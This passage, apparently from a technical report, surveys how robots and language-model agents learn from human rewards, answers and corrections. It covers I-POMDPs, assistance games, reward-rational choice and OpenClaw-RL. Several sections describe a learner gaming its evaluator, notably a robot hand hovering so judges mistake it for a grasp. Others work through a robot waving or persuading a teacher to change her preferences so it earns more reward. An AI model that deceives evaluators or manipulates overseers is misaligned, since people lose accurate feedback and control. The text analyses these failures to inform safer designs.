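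The success label can also come from a machine. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a robot practise eight tasks with cubes, a bowl, a drawer and a mug. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, compared pictures taken before and after each attempt and labelled the attempt a success or a failure. This label was the robot's reward. The labels also determined how much the robot practised each task, with a recent success rate of 40 per cent giving a task six times the weight of one at 90 per cent. A false "success" therefore rewarded the wrong behaviour and reduced the practice that might have corrected it.

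Nobody gave the robot reward labels while it practised, but people recorded 50 demonstrations of each task beforehand and judged the test runs. In one six-hour session of 456 attempts, they also had to rearrange the objects 30 times, mostly after the robot had dropped one in an awkward position. Across five separate training runs, the average success rate in the test runs rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent.

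The automatic judge agreed with human labels on all 100 pairs of pictures in a test. A judge that is wrong 3 per cent of the time would still get all 100 right about one time in 20, and would mislabel around 14 of the 456 attempts. At the end of training, the robot's success rate was 70.4 per cent according to the judge, close to the rate according to people. This is a better check, because the judge's rate should have been clearly higher if the robot had learned to fool it.

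### When the teacher is fooled

Singh and colleagues' questions can correct a classifier that mistakes a failure for a success, but not a teacher who makes the same mistake. In the best-known example, from Christiano and colleagues' comparison method in 2017, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers then added lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

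This can happen because the robot repeats what earns a "yes", without any intention to deceive. Suppose its attempts to grasp succeed 60 per cent of the time and the teacher recognises every success, while the hovering pose looks right to her 90 per cent of the time. Hovering then earns an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for grasping. More labels of the same kind would only make these estimates more precise. VICE-RAQ could make the robot learn the error faster, because it shows the teacher the most convincing images first and adds the ones she accepts to its examples of success.

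The evaluator needs evidence that distinguishes a real grasp from a fake one. A second camera could provide it, or the robot could lift its hand before she answers. If she then mistook hovering for grasping only 10 per cent of the time, the average reward for hovering would fall to 0.1, and the robot would do better to learn to grasp.

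## Combining rewards and answers in one model

A teacher who mistakes a robot's hovering hand for a grasp may press "good", answer "yes" when the robot asks whether it succeeded, and then say "now bring it here". All three signals come from the same false belief. The robot can allow for this only if it has a model of the teacher, which lets it treat everything she does as evidence about what she wants and believes.

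### The teacher as part of the hidden state

Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, proposed such a model. An interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, is a POMDP whose hidden state includes a model of another agent. In their version, the state has three parts:

- the physical state of the world;
- the details of the task, such as the angle at which a screwdriver should meet the screw;
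- the teacher, including her beliefs about the world, the task and the robot.

Words, gestures, gaze, posture and rewards all enter as observations. A key press therefore changes the robot's belief and adds nothing to its return. To choose an action, the robot looks ahead over possible beliefs:

V(b) = R(b) + γ · maxₐ Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V(b′)

Here b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. In early experiments, Woodward and Wood set R(b) to minus the entropy of the belief, so the robot chose actions that would leave it most certain about the task.

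They expected this planning to produce useful conversation without anyone programming it. The robot could interrupt a teacher who keeps explaining a step it already understands and mention the step it is unsure about. It could check whether she intended a signal that seemed odd, or tell her that she had misunderstood its question. Often it would do best to keep quiet, because she is already telling it something useful. The article is a proposal and does not test these predictions with teachers, though I-POMDPs had produced similar exchanges in simple simulations.

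The main difficulty is the amount of computation. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations at each step, the robot must consider a million sequences to plan three steps ahead and 10 billion to plan five. Within each sequence, it must also predict what the teacher will do, which depends on what she thinks the robot will do. The designer has to end this nesting at some level by using a simpler model of the robot or the teacher. The computation grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, the number of steps and the complexity of the state. Woodward and Wood suggested sampling some of the possibilities, but knew of no effective way to do this for planning.

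### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a more specific model, now usually called an assistance game. It is an MDP with two players, a human H and a robot R:

M = (S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ)

Each player has a set of actions, and the next state depends on both players' actions. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ represents what the human wants. Only the human can observe θ. P₀ gives the starting probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a POMDP.

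Because the human and the robot share a reward, the teacher benefits from acting informatively. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) summarises later work on the best pairs of policies, in which the human chooses some actions partly to inform the robot, and the robot interprets them accordingly. Ho and colleagues' teachers used praise to communicate, which fits this description better than it fits the fixed reward function of an MDP.

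### Baking before the answer arrives

A robot could also learn the teacher's reward function first and then act on it. Rohin Shah and colleagues compared this approach with assistance games in 2020. In an interview on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, Shah described three kinds of behaviour that only the assistance game produces.

One is planning around an answer the robot doesn't have yet. In his example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three use the same crust. It can make the crust while she is out, ask which filling she wants when she comes home, and then finish the pie. If she will be back in an hour, the crust takes an hour, and filling and baking take another, the pie is ready an hour after she arrives. A robot that must finish learning before it acts can either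 wait for her and have the pie ready two hours after she arrives, or guess the filling and be right one time in three.

The robot in an assistance game also asks only questions that are relevant to its plans. A robot whose only goal is to learn the whole reward function might ask when Alice likes to eat, what colour she would paint her house and where she would hide from Martians. All three answers would help it infer θ, but only the first is likely to affect what the robot does.

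Lastly, the robot can help with a task while it is still learning from it. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl. A robot that had to finish learning before it helped would watch her bake the whole pie and help the next time.

The two approaches are equivalent if all communication must come before all other action. The extra behaviour therefore comes from mixing communication with other action, as a HOP-POMDP robot already does when it plans a route past people who might answer. Shah and colleagues analysed agents that plan perfectly, so their comparison addresses which problem to pose but not how to solve it.

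### One formula for every signal

To use a signal as evidence, the robot needs to know how probable it is under each possible goal. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a common formula. They treat whatever the teacher does as a choice c from a set C of things she could have done:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum is over all the options c′ in C. The function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, and r is a candidate reward function that scores this behaviour. The teacher is therefore more likely to choose a signal the better it serves her goal. β measures how reliably she picks the best option. She chooses at random when β = 0 and nearly always picks the best option when β is very high.

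| What the teacher does | What she could have done | The behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two clips | Prefer the other | The clip she chose |
| Presses "good" | Press "bad" | What the robot just did |
| Presses "bad" | Press "good" | What she had expected it to do |
| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | Stopping there instead of carrying on |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Give another instruction | Any route that avoids the rug |
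| Writes a reward function | Write a different one | What the robot does with it in training |

With two clips and β = 1, this is the logistic formula that Christiano and colleagues used. The rows for "good" and "bad" are based on MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people judge a learner against what they expect from it. In the last row, even an engineer's programmed reward is only evidence about the true reward, and it is reliable only in situations like those she had in mind.

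What the robot infers depends as much on C, the set of signals the teacher could have given, as on the signal itself. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but a teacher who wanted that would probably have said "Stay where you are". Because C also contains that instruction, the formula assigns a lower probability to the teacher wanting the robot to stand still. The designer has to guess what C contains, and a wrong guess can distort the robot's inference.

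### A press and an answer

Suppose a robot has a parcel for room A or room B and gives each a probability of 0.5. It turns towards A, and the teacher presses "good". If A is right, the turn is 1.39 points better than she expected, and if B is right, it is 0.85 points worse. With β = 1, the formula gives "good" a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.3 under B, so

P(A | "good") = 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

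The robot then asks which room she means, and she answers "A". If her answers are right 90 per cent of the time,

P(A | "good", "A") = 0.73 × 0.9 / (0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1) = 0.96

The order of the press and the answer makes no difference. The press multiplies the odds on A by 0.8/0.3 and the answer multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, so the odds are 24 to 1 either way. Jeon and colleagues combine any number of signals in the same way, by multiplying their probabilities under each reward function. This is valid if the signals are independent once the reward function is known.

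### When one mistake causes both signals

That condition fails if the teacher has misread the delivery note. Suppose misreading is the only reason her answers are wrong one time in ten, and that her presses also depend on which room she thinks the note names. Her answer then reveals which room she read, and her press adds nothing because it is only a less reliable clue to the same thing.

| Signals received | P(A) if the robot treats them as independent | P(A) if all depend on one reading of the note |
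|---|---|---|
| Answer "A" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One "good" and the answer "A" | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Five times "good" and the answer "A" | 0.999 | 0.90 |

With one press, the robot estimates its chance of error at 4 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent. With five presses, its estimate falls below 0.1 per cent. Earlier, three identical answers from one person caused the same overconfidence. Here the overconfidence is harder to notice because the signals look different.

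The designer can fix this by adding what the teacher read to the hidden state, which Woodward and Wood's model allows. The robot then has one belief about the room and another about how the teacher read the note, and both her rewards and her answers depend on that reading. It can infer that more praise will not help, but that scanning the note or asking a colleague might. This approach requires a larger state and works only if the designer has anticipated this kind of mistake.

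### Choosing between kinds of feedback

A common formula also lets the robot compare how much information different kinds of feedback should provide. Jeon and colleagues tested this in eight simulated 25-by-25 grids, four for teaching and four for testing, where the reward depended on the colours of the cells. In each of ten rounds, the robot asked for either a demonstration or a comparison of two routes, whichever should rule out more candidate reward functions. The researchers averaged the results over 50 true reward functions.

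Demonstrations ruled out many candidates at first but soon stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but could distinguish between more similar candidates. The robot that used both lost less reward in the test grids than the one that used only demonstrations, and it reached this level in fewer rounds than the one that used only comparisons. It did best when it started with demonstrations and then moved on to comparisons. Designers of two earlier systems had chosen this order by hand.

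The simulated teacher made no mistakes, and the robot did not take her time into account. Cakmak and Thomaz's participants took far longer to give a demonstration than to answer a yes-or-no question, so a robot that considered the teacher's time might switch to comparisons sooner.

Jeon and colleagues also combined three kinds of feedback in an example where a robot arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 possible weightings of these aims. A hand-written reward worked in two training scenes, but many of the weightings that fitted it gave bad movements in two new scenes. Adding one improved movement and one comparison as feedback left only weightings that gave the right movement in all four scenes. The example illustrates the method but doesn't show how well ordinary teachers would do.

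When a teacher can respond in several ways, her choice among them is also informative. If she switches the robot off when she could have nudged its arm, she probably thinks a nudge would not have been enough. Jeon and colleagues call this choice of response a meta-choice and apply the same formula to it.

### Evaluation and direction in one reply

Users of software agents often judge and instruct in the same sentence. "You should have checked the file first", for example, criticises the last action and names a better one. OpenClaw-RL, a 2026 framework from researchers at Princeton University, trains a language-model agent on both the criticism and the instruction while people are using it. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes the framework's two methods.

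In Binary RL, the simpler method, an evaluation model uses the user's reply to classify the agent's last action as good, bad or neutral, and this classification serves as the reward. A repeated question, for instance, suggests that the first answer was unsatisfactory.

The other method turns the reply into a hint of one to three sentences and adds it to the original request. The agent's own model then recalculates the probability of each token in its old answer. Training encourages the tokens that the hint made more likely and discourages those it made less likely. For example, if the old answer opened with a bold heading whose probability drops from 0.30 to 0.05 with the hint, training makes such headings less likely.

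In one test, a language model played a student who wanted homework help that did not read like AI writing. The agent's score for matching the student's wishes started at 0.17.

| Method | After 8 training steps | After 16 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Binary RL | 0.25 | – |
| Hints | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | – |

Hints alone nearly reached the same level with twice the training, so much of the benefit of combining the methods may be faster training. With a simulated teacher who wanted friendly and specific comments on homework, the combination raised the score from 0.22 to 0.90. Step-by-step evaluation also helped agents that use software tools (from 0.17 to 0.30) but made little difference to those that operate graphical interfaces (from 0.31 to 0.33).

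OpenClaw-RL combines the two signals without forming a belief about the user's goal. It uses the evaluation as a reward, while the hint directly changes which words the agent chooses. This avoids the planning problem of an I-POMDP, but the agent cannot represent uncertainty about what the user wants. If the evaluation model misreads the user's reply, the reward and the hint can both be wrong. Simulated users with fixed preferences are an easy test of this method.

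### When the model of the teacher is wrong

Every method that treats signals as evidence depends on a model of how people produce them. Jeon and colleagues warn that if that model is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

A common error is to assume the teacher already knows what she likes. Suppose she has tried neither of two kinds of coffee and picks one at random. A robot that expects her to pick her favourite 90 per cent of the time now assigns a probability of 0.9 to that coffee being her favourite and keeps serving it, although she would have tried the other one too if left alone. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies simulated people who are still learning which of several options is best. A robot with the correct model of how they learned could help all four kinds of imperfect learner tested. When the robot assumed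 that the person knew the best option and made only random slips, its help could leave her worse off than no help. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, one of the researchers later called this set-up probably the simplest assistance game in which a person is still learning about her own rewards.

Teachers may also mislead a robot on purpose. If one owner slightly prefers the cups on the high shelf and another strongly prefers the low one, a robot that maximises their total satisfaction should use the low shelf. The first owner can get her way by exaggerating her preference. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) examine a partial remedy, in which people reveal their preferences through choices they must live with for a while, so pretending leaves them worse off during that time.

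Du, Tiomkin and colleagues' robot tries to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much control she has over what happens next, without inferring her goal. In their example, a room has four doors, and a goal-inferring robot mistakenly concludes that she wants door B. Their robot instead opens B and C, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C. This works even if no designer listed her destination. But the robot cannot bring her a cup this way, because it never learns that she wants one.

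### What the teacher cannot see

In the 2016 assistance game, the human has complete information and the robot does not. Real teachers, however, see only part of what happens. Suppose a robot delivers parcels around a corner, and the teacher presses "good" after 90 per cent of successful deliveries and 80 per cent of failed ones, because successes and failures look alike from her desk. If the robot initially considers success and failure equally likely, a press should raise its estimated probability of success to only 0.53. If it assumes that she sees everything and would approve just 10 per cent of failures, it arrives at 0.90.

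An I-POMDP can represent the difference because it includes the teacher's beliefs about the physical world. The robot could then calculate that a photograph of the delivered parcel would make her next press more informative. But the robot needs a good estimate of what she can see, and designers may discover a blind spot only afterwards, as they did when Christiano and colleagues' judges were fooled by a robot hand.

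### The cost of planning

Exact planning has so far been possible only in small problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) identifies planning under uncertainty and modelling users accurately as two obstacles to larger assistance games. Most earlier games had about ten possible goals or fewer, while its game has around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for a computer to store a probability for each.

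Researchers have responded by simplifying the problem or accepting approximate solutions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an exact solution to the game for cases where a single step can resolve all of the robot's uncertainty. This could suit a robot that needs one reply to know which cup to fetch, but not one that learns its owner's habits over weeks. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, by Woodward, Finn and Hausman, trains the robot with a partner who knows the task, so the robot learns beforehand how to interact instead of calculating everything on the spot.

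There are also limits that better engineering cannot remove. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, deals with a human and an assistant who play the same game many times. The human sees the hidden state, while the assistant sees only her actions. Success is measured by

α · (reward of the best pair of policies in hindsight) − reward earned

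Their algorithms keep this quantity small relative to the number of rounds for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would have earned 1,000 points, the algorithms guarantee roughly 630, minus a term that shrinks relative to the number of rounds as the game goes on. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in general unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised programs could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The 63 per cent is a worst case, so the algorithms might do much better on a particular household task. But the guarantee requires the human to follow her half of the algorithm, and the teachers in this report's experiments followed their own habits.

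### Influencing the teacher

A robot that plans ahead to maximize future human reward has a reason to influence the person who gives it. Suppose a teacher normally rewards half of the robot's correct steps, but rewards 80 per cent of them for ten steps after it waves at her. Waving takes one step and earns no reward. Over 11 steps, a robot that makes no mistakes can expect 8 rewards if it waves first and 5.5 if it only works. This differs from a positive circuit, in which the robot exploits the teacher's rewards without changing how she gives them. The more accurately the robot can predict her, the more opportunities it will find to influence her rewards.

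Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive that training from human feedback creates. In the parcel example, the robot earns its reward for reaching the right room, and waving doesn't change which room is right. Waving also makes her praise less informative. If waving raises the probability that she presses "good" to 0.95 under A and 0.8 under B, a press raises the robot's belief in A from 0.5 to only 0.54, instead of the 0.73 it would reach without waving. A robot that accounts for this does better if it doesn't wave before she judges its work.

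The argument depends on what the robot maximises. Woodward and Wood's robot might occasionally look at its teacher so that she keeps believing it is paying attention. They count this as a benefit because she then doesn't waste time checking. But if the robot's reward is its own certainty about the task, looking at her is equally useful whether or not her belief is true.

The argument also assumes that what the teacher wants is fixed, as θ is in the 2016 definition. Suppose she can change her mind, and the robot can earn 10 points if she wants A but only 4 if she wants B, because B is harder. If the robot's reward depends on what she wants at the time, it gains 6 points by persuading her to want A instead of B. The designer could remove this gain by scoring the robot on what she wanted at the start, but then it would have no reason to follow her when she changes her mind for reasons of her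 own.
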